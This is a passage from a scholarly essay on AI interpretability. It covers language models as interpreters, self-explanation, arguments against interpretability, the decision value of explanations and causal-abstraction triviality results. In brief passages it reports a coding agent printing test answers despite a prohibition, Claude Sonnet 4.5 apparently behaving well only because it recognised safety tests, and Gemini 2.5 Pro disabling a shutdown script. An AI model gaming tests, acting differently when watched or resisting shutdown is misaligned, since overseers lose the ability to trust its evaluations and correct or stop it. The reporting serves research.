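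Singh and colleagues compared 467 models from nine runs with 16 standard ones, ranking them all by accuracy from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). TabPFN, a neural network for tables, was the most accurate standard model, with a rank of 0.16, but GPT-4o passed only 17% of the held-out tests after reading the model's text. GPT-4o passed 69% with ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear formula, but the most readable standard models had ranks of 0.60 or worse. Among the new models, HingeEBM had a rank of 0.19 and a test score of 71%, and another had a rank of 0.36 and a score of 80%.

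The results did not depend much on the choice of GPT-4o as the reader. When GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 took the tests, their scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.83 and 0.85, respectively. But all three readers are language models and may well have similar strengths and weaknesses. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures interpretability for humans, which they did not test.

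The coding agent's prompt prohibited writing out the answers to the tests, but some of its programs printed them anyway, especially those by Codex at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o then did well on the development tests and much worse on the held-out ones. The Alignment Research Center chooses its questions at random to prevent this.

The held-out tests are less good at detecting subtler mismatches between a text and the model it describes. HingeEBM prints a single slope for each input but predicts with a more complicated function, so an agent that reads the text learns a simplification. The tests reveal this only if the simplification leads to an answer outside the permitted margin. In some tests, the correct answer comes from the formula that generated the data, so a text that described the data well could pass even if it described the model badly. A high score is therefore good evidence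 that a text is intelligible to a language model, but weaker evidence that it is faithful to the model it describes.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the new models were useful in practice. Four AI agents answered questions about 13 datasets, with and without a package of ten new models, and GPT-4o graded their work against analyses by human experts. The package raised the average grade by 73% for the weakest agent and by 8% for the strongest. When the researchers recommended existing packages in the same words, the reported grades changed by less than 4%. On mortgage data, the printed coefficients drew attention to a small effect of gender, and one agent's grade rose from 4.6 to 8.6 out of 10. GPT-4o had also been the reader during development, so its grades are not completely independent. Still, if agents analyse data better with a text, they are using it, and on the functional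 view that makes them interpreters.

### Human explanations as the answer key

Anyone can check an answer about HingeEBM by running it. An agent's account of what a component does inside a language model is harder to check, so researchers often compare it with one that human experts have published. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this is a fair test.

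They chose six published analyses. In one task, a model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Human researchers had found which attention heads (components that select the earlier words a model draws on) were involved and had grouped them by function. For example, "name mover" heads copy the correct name to the end of the sentence.

An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components without their roles. For each component, it proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments and revised the hypotheses, making about 14 tool calls on average. Claude also sorted the components into groups. For comparison, Claude wrote explanations in a single step from a fixed set of results. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the published descriptions. The agent and the single-step version both did fairly well, and the agent was no better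 overall.

But the published descriptions were not always right. Experts had labelled one head a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the previous word. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 other texts. The previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this head accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

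An agent could also get credit for recalling a published explanation. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the "Mary and John" task without having it run any experiments, it listed the heads and their roles from the published paper. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the paper. Claude did not mention this during its analysis, and most of its explanations used different terms from the paper's. For another task, Claude guessed a mechanism close to the published one.

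To test whether Claude was using the evidence at all, they mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the mixture was noise, so it was not relying on memory alone. With less noise its accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that it remembered the answer or could still see the pattern.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on a human explanation. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely affect the model's output. They used this to score groupings of heads on a scale from −1 to 1. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. In three of the five tasks tested this way, the agent's best run scored higher than the experts. The test can't detect a wrong label on a correct group, but it measures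 both human and machine groupings against the model's behaviour.

### Models that explain themselves

The medical program MYCIN could explain its decisions in the 1970s, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. It followed explicit rules, so it could show the doctor which one it had applied. A language model has no such rule to show, but it might have information about its own computation that an outsider lacks. Researchers call this the privileged access hypothesis. If it is true, a model may be its own best interpreter.

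In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found evidence that a machine can be the interpreter. They trained several models to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B and compared the descriptions with reference labels. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, while Qwen3-8B, a different model of the same size, scored 70. In another task, the trained models had to predict how Qwen's answers would change if someone removed a hint from a question. Qwen was exactly right 83% of the time and Llama 58%.

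But the closely related Llama-3-8B described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. A much larger Llama model did worse, scoring 64, until the researchers gave it a better way of translating the smaller model's activations into its own, which raised its score to 74. Li and colleagues conclude that similarity between the two models' activations matters. The advantage seems to come from a shared way of representing information internally, which a related model can have too.

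Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations that models give of their own decisions. A model might decide that a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predict what it would decide about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

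(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Measuring improvement also avoids a problem with the audience view, which implies that every model is interpretable to an exact copy of itself. The copy already predicts the model perfectly, so an explanation cannot improve its predictions.

Across 18 models, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. However, 5% to 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For instance, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures, but it did swerve when Mayne and colleagues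 swapped the men and women.

Other experiments found no consistent advantage of this kind. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, trained models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect answers, and Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with their behaviour. Their answers about AI agents in general predicted their behaviour about as well (0.28), and the average of other models' answers about themselves predicted it better (0.35). The models also described themselves more favourably than a typical AI agent.

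*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a contrary result from training a model to describe a fixed record of its own behaviour. The model's behaviour changed during training, and its descriptions came to fit the new behaviour better than they fit the record.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access "mixed", which seems fair. The advantage is clearest when a model works directly with activations like its own, and small or absent when it has to predict its own behaviour from a description. Some positive results may have simpler explanations. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) mentions one case in which similarity between models explained most of an apparent advantage. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model that correctly reports its preferences after training may have stored a fact about itself without observing how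 it makes a decision.

The functional view doesn't require a model to have privileged access to its own workings. If Qwen predicts Llama's behavior better than Llama does, then Qwen is the better interpreter for that task.

### Is a good score enough?

Teachers judge students' understanding by what the students say and do, so it seems unfair to demand more from a machine. Many people will object that a score is not understanding. GPT-4o passed some tests because the answers were in the text, and Claude could describe a circuit it had read about. But a student who has seen the exam paper can also pass without understanding the subject, and a teacher who suspects this will ask new questions.

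This reply is convincing, but the same result can be weaker evidence about a machine than about a person. A teacher testing a student on a linear formula may check only whether the student can work out y from x, because in the teacher's experience students who can do this can usually work out x from y with some effort. GPT-4o worked out y from x but failed to work out x from y. Claude could recite the published account of a circuit, yet its explanations did not match that account perfectly. Until researchers know which abilities go together in language models, they need to test each ability they care about.

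The other worry is that someone still has to interpret the score. A developer who learns that GPT-4o passed 71% of the tests on HingeEBM knows very little about HingeEBM. She may know enough to choose it for an AI agent, provided she understands the test questions and where the correct answers came from. This takes some competence, but much less than following the model itself. If another program interprets the score for her, she has to know whether that program is reliable, and the regress of interpreters could start again. In practice, she can stop it by checking the program's decisions against actual outcomes.

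Whether a person needs to understand more than the score depends on what the explanation is for. If a program finds the cause of a fault in a model and repairs it without breaking anything else, the engineers may be content never to read its explanation. But CK wanted to contest the refusal of her phone contract, and knowing that GPT-4o can predict the company's credit scores would not help her do that.

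## The view that the concept of interpretability can be dropped

If the need for an explanation depends on what someone wants it for, we could start with the purpose and ask what would serve it, which may not be an explanation. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses can test a model on patients whose diagnoses it already knows. A bank that worries about discrimination can check whether its model refuses more women than men with the same finances. On this view, it is a mistake to ask whether interpretability presupposes an interpreter, because nobody needs interpretability as such.

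### One solution among several

Maya Krishnan makes the best-known case for this view in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues, in part, that the notion is unclear. If an interpretable model is one that people can understand, that could mean understanding its output, the process that led to the output, or the reasons that justify it. In a neural network, people can understand one of these without understanding the others. Pedeferri (2021), in a summary also called *Against Interpretability*, quotes her comparison with someone who is asked why they gave an answer and replies by describing how their neurons fired. The reply may be true, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether the answer was good.

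Researchers have since offered exact definitions, such as the one by Barbiero and colleagues for a user with a fixed vocabulary. Krishnan could answer that we can't tell whether an exact definition is the right one until we know what people wanted interpretability for.

She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, and that when they treat it as the goal, they mistake one possible solution for the problem. If they want justified beliefs, a model with a good enough track record may provide them. If they want to prevent discrimination, they can examine the model's decisions and its training data.

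Krishnan also considers a doctor who must combine a model's diagnosis with her own. If the two agree and the model relies on different signs of disease than she does, she can be more confident in the diagnosis. If it relies on the same signs, the agreement suggests that she reads them well, but the model's diagnosis isn't an independent second opinion. Krishnan thinks researchers can find out which features a model uses by testing it, without following the steps of its calculation.

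But finding out what a model relies on is already a way of explaining it. Researchers found that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow by altering its inputs, and its reliance on snow explains why it mistook a husky for a wolf. Krishnan's proposal therefore drops the demand that people follow a model's inner workings, but it keeps many explanations. She says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

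### Trusting a good record

The idea that a good track record is enough comes from reliabilism, a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer does not know how the process works. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* suggests that most people who rely on machine learning implicitly accept this theory. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews several arguments for reliabilism or similar views, along with Krishnan's argument, and finds none conclusive.

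Alex London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They rely on trials, and doctors who relied on plausible theories instead have sometimes harmed their patients. Buijsman replies that a diagnostic model replaces the doctor's judgement rather than the drug, and a doctor can give reasons for a prescription even if she can't explain the chemistry. This reply is only half convincing, because her reason may be that the drug worked in trials, and she could say the same about the model.

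Scott Robbins thinks that anyone who demands explanations faces a catch-22. An explanation helps only if people can tell good grounds for a decision from bad ones, but if they know the good grounds, they could write them into an ordinary program and do without machine learning. Buijsman answers this well by pointing out that people can often recognise bad grounds without being able to state a complete rule. For example, anybody can see that snow in the background is the wrong reason to call an animal a wolf, even though no one has written a rule that picks out wolves in photographs.

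Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue that explanation tools lead to a regress. If a tool produces a heatmap of which inputs influenced a model's output, users need some reason to believe the heatmap, and if that reason has to come from another tool, the same problem arises again. Buijsman replies that some explanations correctly describe part of a model's behaviour and don't need another tool to confirm them. He includes heatmaps, which seems too generous, since a model trained on random labels can produce much the same saliency map as a properly trained one. Counterfactual explanations are a better example. If a bank tells an applicant that an income of €35,000 would have been enough, anyone with access to the model can enter that income and check the result. Durán has continued to defend reliabilism, most recently in *Beyond Transparency* (2026).

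Buijsman's strongest objection is about single cases. A model that is right 95% of the time may still be wrong about a particular patient. Software can alert the doctor that this patient is unlike those in the training data, but it can't show whether the model has handled the unusual case sensibly, whereas the model's reasons might. Buijsman admits that it is partly an empirical question whether people notice more mistakes when they know a model's reasons, and the evidence so far isn't encouraging. A meta-analysis cited by Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions people made with AI's help.

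Buijsman also adds aims that Krishnan leaves out, including contestability, the ability to challenge a decision. Testing serves this aim less well than the others. Suppose the company that assessed CK had shown that its scores were right for 95% of customers. She still could not have argued that she was one of the other 5%, because she would not have known what had counted against her. Someone could find that out by testing the system on altered versions of her data, but the result would help her only if she understood it, so contestability requires an interpreter.

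### What an explanation is worth to a loan officer

Guo and colleagues accept that explanations are a means to an end and try to measure how well they serve that end. Their method requires someone to first specify a decision, including the possible actions, the facts that are uncertain at the time, how likely those facts are, and how good or bad each action would be in each case. The value of an explanation is how much it improves that decision.

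Suppose a loan officer handles 100 applications, 12 of them from people who will default. Each loan to a defaulter costs the bank €1,000, and each good borrower turned away costs it €500. The officer sees the applicants' data and a model's predictions. We can compare her with an ideal agent who knows exactly how the data relate to defaults and always chooses the action with the lowest expected loss.

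| Who decides | Defaulters approved | Good borrowers refused | Loss (thousands of euros) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal agent who knows only the default rate, and so approves everyone | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Officer without an explanation | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Officer with an explanation | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Ideal agent with the data and predictions | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The explanation saves 3, which Guo and colleagues call its behavioural value. The other rows show whether that is a lot. The difference between 12 and 4 is the theoretic value, the most that anyone could gain by telling these applicants apart. It doesn't depend on the explanation, and if it were close to zero, there would be little point in testing explanations on this decision. The officer achieves some of this gain without the explanation. An ideal agent who saw only her approvals and refusals could do no better than copy them and lose 10.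 That leaves 6 to gain, and the explanation provides half of it.

We might expect the ideal agent to do better still with the explanation. In fact she loses 4 with it and 4 without it. Someone computed the explanation from the applicant's data and the model's prediction, and the ideal agent already has both, so for her

p(default | data, prediction, explanation) = p(default | data, prediction).

Her probabilities and her choice don't change. By the same reasoning, she doesn't need the prediction if she has all the data that went into it. Guo and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers people an explanation of this kind assumes that those people fall short of the ideal.

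They applied the method to earlier experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and heatmaps that highlighted the words most important to a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlapped. In another, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations helped by more than a point. The method could have predicted this failure, because the explanations contained almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's unaided judgements already reflected.

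The random heatmaps are a problem for the proposal to replace interpretability with usefulness. They did not explain anything, but people who saw them made better decisions, perhaps because the highlighting made them read more closely. We therefore can't tell whether an explanation is faithful from whether it improves people's decisions.

### The interpreter as an ideal agent

This method requires two interpreters, the officer and the ideal agent, although it was supposed to make questions about interpreters unnecessary. The ideal agent counts as one because someone has to say what she knows and can work out.

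If the ideal agent were the only interpreter, the old problem would return in a worse form, because every model is interpretable to a reader with unlimited memory and patience, and no explanation has any value to her. She sets the limit of what is possible, but an explanation gets its value from the officer's shortcomings. Guo and colleagues describe two. A misinformed agent takes in only a blurred version of the data, so an explanation helps if it is easier to learn from than the data are. A misoptimising agent has the right probabilities but doesn't reliably choose the best action. An officer with neither problem would gain nothing from an explanation, and one that confused her would have negative value.

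So the method needs an interpreter after all, but this seems closer to a solution than to the old problem. Anyone who claims that an explanation is useful must say who will use it and for which decision, and an experiment can then show whether they are right. Comparison with the ideal agent also makes it harder to exaggerate an explanation's value by choosing a convenient audience. If unaided officers lost 15, an explanation that reduced their loss to 12 would look as good as the one in the example, but the table would show that they could have done equally well by approving everyone.

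The ideal agent's benchmark, however, depends partly on human choices about how to group cases. Researchers have to estimate what she knows from a limited set of cases. If every case is a different X-ray, an agent who has memorised them all will seem perfect, so Guo and colleagues sort similar cases into groups and let her distinguish only between groups.

A harder problem is that someone has to fix in advance what counts as a good decision. A reader raised this in a comment on Jessica Hullman's blog post "Why does explainable AI miss the mark?" Suppose a model recommends refusing a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant's job is less secure because she is trans. A loan officer might approve the loan for that reason. By the bank's measure, the explanation has made the officer's decision worse, but the officer may think it has shown that the measure was wrong. Hullman agreed that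 a fuller theory should cover cases in which someone has specified the decision badly.

### Interpretability researchers change course

Some researchers who try to explain neural networks have also begun to judge their work by how useful it is. Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda told Robert Wiblin in a July 2025 interview that he had given up that hope, and in December his team set out its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team recommends that researchers pick a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, find a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first.

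The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error was useful for. Nanda (2025), in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders. They were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler tools worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

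Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. In 2025, its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of certain safety tests, apparently because it recognized them as tests. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference from its activations while it ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers only partly understood the model, and the method needed just one pair of prompts.

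This shows that people can get useful results without a complete explanation, but not that they can do without explanations altogether. The subtracted difference might have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case the researchers would have caused the 8% rather than revealed it. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility and think it unlikely, but nobody can rule it out without some idea of what the subtraction does inside the model.

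In another of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They wanted to know why the model had resisted, and they found out without looking at its activations. They have dropped the demand for complete understanding, but their proxy tasks can themselves be tests of understanding, such as discovering a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model.

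Guo and colleagues welcome this turn towards practical tasks but think it needs more theory. If a method scores badly on a task, the method may be poor, people may have used it badly, or the task may have left little room for improvement. They examined these possibilities with a task in which Qwen3-14B, standing in for a human auditor, had to decide from autoencoder features whether someone had trained a model on toxic comments. An ideal agent needed only three features to get nearly all the available benefit, so the explanations contained enough information. Qwen failed to use most of it, as three features raised its accuracy by only 2 percentage points and five raised it by 4.

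### Understanding for its own sake

Several researchers objected that people who always ask what an explanation is for will miss the most important explanations. In a reply to Nanda and colleagues, Richard Ngo asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict, before coming up with their theories, how those theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected curiosity may produce the biggest breakthroughs. They think some researchers should follow it, but too many already do.

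In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts defends the field differently, by listing improvements that came out of it. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of attributing a network's outputs to its inputs to find a better image classifier. This is a good answer to people who think interpretability has been useless, but in giving it Potts accepts that usefulness is the right test.

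In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao argues that researchers should still try to understand networks fully. He compares partial methods to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also thinks people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model. This second benefit is hard to measure with a proxy task, because researchers can't test models that don't exist yet.

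Gao points to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads to describe how a model completes the sentence about Mary and John. His team can now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, though only in models it trained specially to be easy to interpret. He admits that every method still scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation.

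One commenter asked Gao who was supposed to have this full understanding. If it is a person who can answer any question about a model, the goal looks impossible, because a large model contains far more detail than anyone can hold in mind. Unlimited time for each question would not help, because to be sure of even one answer, the person would have to check that nothing elsewhere in the model undermines it. If answers that are probably right are enough, the commenter did not see how the ambitious programme differed from the pragmatic one.

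## Whether faithfulness can be defined without limiting the interpreter

Even if nobody could hold a full explanation of a large model in mind, someone who thinks explanations are facts about the model could still ask whether a given explanation is true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would check whether the explanation's intermediate steps match the model's activations. But activations have no labels, so someone has to translate them into the explanation's terms, and with enough freedom, they can make almost any explanation match.

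The most developed theory of such matches is causal abstraction. According to this theory, an algorithm describes a network if changing a value in the algorithm always has the same effect as making the corresponding change in the network.

### Swapping values between runs

A standard test case is a task that psychologists devised to study abstract reasoning in children and animals. The input is four objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, written (x<sub>1</sub> = x<sub>2</sub>) = (x<sub>3</sub> = x<sub>4</sub>). An obvious algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the two results.

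If the objects are a cup, a cup, a hat and a shoe, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the algorithm's answer is no. In a second run, on a hat, a cup, a shoe and a shoe, the left pair doesn't match. Copying that result into the first run gives it two pairs that don't match, so its answer changes to yes. A researcher who thinks that certain activations in a network hold the result for the left pair can copy those activations between runs in the same way and see whether the network's answer changes too. This is called an interchange intervention, and the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

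Early versions of the method assumed that each variable in the algorithm had its own neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail with a tiny network that should answer yes only if its inputs p and q are both 1. Its two hidden units hold

h<sub>1</sub> = 0.94p − 0.34q and h<sub>2</sub> = 0.34p + 0.94q,

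and it answers yes if they add up to more than 1.8. The network is always right. But suppose we assume that h<sub>1</sub> stores p and h<sub>2</sub> stores q. When p = 0 and q = 1, the units hold −0.34 and 0.94. If we copy in the value of h<sub>1</sub> from a run where both inputs are 1, which is 0.60, the answer should change to yes. The total is only 1.54, so it stays no.

The swap fails because each unit mixes the two inputs. The point (h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>) is the point (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, make the swap and then reapply the rotation, the network outputs yes.

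The function that undoes the mixing is called an alignment map. It converts a layer's activations into new values, some of which stand for the algorithm's variables. It must be reversible so that researchers can edit these values and convert them back into activations. Geiger and colleagues allowed only rotations and searched by computer for the one with the highest accuracy. For a network trained on the equality task, they found a rotation with 100% accuracy.

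Even with rotations, a perfect score can be misleading. Geiger and colleagues also got 100% on a language model that had learned to judge whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". Their algorithm had a single variable for this relation, but the matching activations held only the identities of the two words. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, so the test couldn't distinguish a stored relation from stored word identities. In the equality network, by contrast, they could not break down the result for each pair into the objects in it.

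### One cut or two

How much a reader can find in a network depends on what the reader can compute. For example, two networks could each take two bits and have one hidden value.

| Input | Do the bits differ? | Hidden value in network A | Hidden value in network B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | No | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 01 | Yes | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 10 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 11 | No | 0.9 | 0.2 |

Suppose a reader sees only the hidden value and can cut the number line at one point, giving one answer below the cut and another above it. For network B, a cut at 0.5 shows whether the bits differ. For network A, no single cut works, because the correct answers, from the lowest hidden value to the highest, are no, yes, yes, no. A reader with two cuts, at 0.25 and 0.8, gets them all right.

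In Claude Shannon's information theory, the two hidden values are equally informative, because each one identifies the input exactly. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that does distinguish them. They start with a family V of allowed predictors. Each predictor gives a probability to every possible answer, and its loss is −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the right one. Let H<sub>V</sub>(Y) be the lowest average loss that anything in V can achieve without seeing X, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) the lowest when it can see X. The usable information is the difference:

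I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X).

In our example, X is the hidden value and Y is whether the bits differ. If all four inputs are equally likely, a reader without X does best to give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. A one-cut reader of network A does best to cut between 0.1 and 0.4. The answer is always no below the cut, where the loss is zero, and yes in two cases out of three above it, where the average loss is 0.92 bits. Three quarters of inputs fall above the cut, so the overall loss is 0.69 bits and the usable information is 0.31 bits. Two-cut readers have 1 bit of usable information.

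If V contains every function, usable information is the same as Shannon information. Xu and colleagues compare a plain message with an encrypted copy. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could learn as much from the copy as from the message, but a real one learns almost nothing from the copy. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) accordingly calls the measure "observer-relative".

Unlike Shannon's information, usable information can increase when someone processes the data. If we replace each hidden value in network A with its distance from 0.6, we get 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a one-cut reader can now separate the answers at 0.25. Her usable information rises from 0.31 bits to 1 bit, although we told her nothing new about the input.

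An alignment map also processes activations before anyone reads them, so limiting the reader doesn't help unless the map is limited too. An unrestricted map can do the processing that the reader would otherwise have to do.

### How to rescue a wrong account

The network discussed earlier computes y = 3a + 2b by adding a and b, doubling the sum and adding a again. When a = 2 and b = 5, changing the sum from 7 to 8 raised the output from 16 to 18, which seemed to refute the researcher who thought the network tripled a and doubled b.

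She has a reply if she can choose the alignment map. Suppose the layer holds two values, the sum s = a + b and a itself, which the network needs for its last step. She can translate them as 3a and 2(s − a). When s = 7 and a = 2, these are 6 and 10, as her account requires. Changing s to 8 turns the 10 into 12, so the total is 18, and she can say her account predicted the result. No change to these two values could refute her, because 3a + 2(s − a) always equals the 2s + a that the network computes.

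But if she may only rotate the pair of values, she fails, because no rotation produces one value that depends only on a and another that depends only on b. So whether her account is faithful depends on which maps we allow.

Other researchers have found this kind of ambiguity in trained networks. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

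Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. It applies to any algorithm that gives the right answers for a task and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
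- In every layer, for each possible output, some activations would lead the network to give it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some alignment map makes the algorithm match the network perfectly on every swap between runs.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Because no layer loses information, the map can use the activations to calculate which input the network received, and then the value the algorithm's variable should have. It stores this value in one place and everything else in the spare ones. If a researcher changes the value, the reverse map calculates the algorithm's new output and picks activations that make the network produce the same output. So the map itself runs the algorithm, and the network only has to pass on the result.

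Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are reasonable but concede that two of them, about lost information and reachable outputs, can fail. The theorem also establishes only that a map exists, so they tested whether a computer could learn one from examples.

### Finding an algorithm in a random network

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest leaves the neurons as they are, the next can rotate them, and the most powerful is itself a reversible neural network. With rotations, the equality algorithm matched a small trained network well in the early layers and much worse in the third. With the most powerful map, it matched almost perfectly in every layer, so the difference between layers depended on the map.

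They then tried networks that could not do the task at all. For the language models, the task was to complete a sentence like the one about Mary and John. The algorithm had a single internal variable, which represented the order of the names.

| Network | Can it do the task? | Accuracy with the most powerful maps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small network trained on the equality task | Yes | Nearly perfect |
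| The same kind of network with random weights | No | Over 80% |
| Pythia language model with 410 million weights, trained | Yes | Nearly perfect |
| Pythia models with 31 and 70 million weights, trained | No | Lower than with random weights |
| Pythia models of all sizes with random weights | No | Perfect |

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't predict the results for random networks. Since those networks haven't been trained, a match can hardly show that they use the algorithm, and the map must have learned the task instead.

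Training does affect how powerful the map needs to be, though. The largest Pythia model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. A map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. Rotations came close only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's. Sutter and colleagues are tempted to conclude that the model stores the variable in a form that a rotation can uncover, but they admit that they can't justify this formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

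The learned maps worked on new sentences, but when Sutter and colleagues tested one on names that were not in its training set, its accuracy was low. In the equality task, even the most powerful map reached only about 50% accuracy for an algorithm that begins by copying the first object. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the map was still too weak, since the activations seem to contain the information.

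Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The usual statistics picked out brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run many comparisons without correcting for chance. Feature attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods have all produced plausible explanations of random networks. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. For Pythia, the random model is an obvious alternative. It also gets a perfect score with the most powerful map, so that score is no evidence about what training did, but a high score with rotations is some evidence.

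### Probes, rocks and walls

Researchers had already argued about this in the case of probes. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property that the network never computed. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on arbitrary ones, which it can only memorise. In 2020, Tiago Pimentel, one of Sutter's co-authors, and other colleagues objected that the most accurate probe, however complex, gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. In another paper that year, he and his colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, while Elena Voita and Ivan Titov counted the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, nobody settled the dispute.

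In terms of usable information, the two sides seem to have been asking different questions. If V contains every function, a probe measures all the information in the activations, which may be everything about the input. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that activations can contain a lot of information about something in such a tangled form that little of it is usable. With a smaller V, the probe measures what a particular kind of reader could extract from the activations. Neither quantity shows whether the network uses the information, which is why many researchers turned to interventions. Sutter and colleagues' result shows that interventions also need a limit on the reader.

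Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised an older version of this problem when they argued that, on a naive view of computation, practically any object implements any program. Searle wrote that by this standard the wall behind him was running a word processor. Suppose a rock passes through four states, r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>4</sub>, as it warms in the sun, while a program passes through the states A, B, A, C. If we let A stand for r<sub>1</sub> or r<sub>3</sub>, B for r<sub>2</sub> and C for r<sub>4</sub>, the rock has gone through the program's states in the right order.

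David Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would have happened with other inputs, whereas our labels for the rock cover only what did happen. He added that a program's state usually has several parts, that each must correspond to a separate part of the object, and that the object's parts must affect one another as the program's parts do.

This rules out the rock, but the networks in Sutter and colleagues' theorem meet the same kind of demands. Someone can change one value without disturbing the others, and the change has the effect that the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). The theorem is weaker in one respect, because it covers only networks that already solve the task, so it doesn't imply that a rock can sort X-rays.

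### Implementation without explanation

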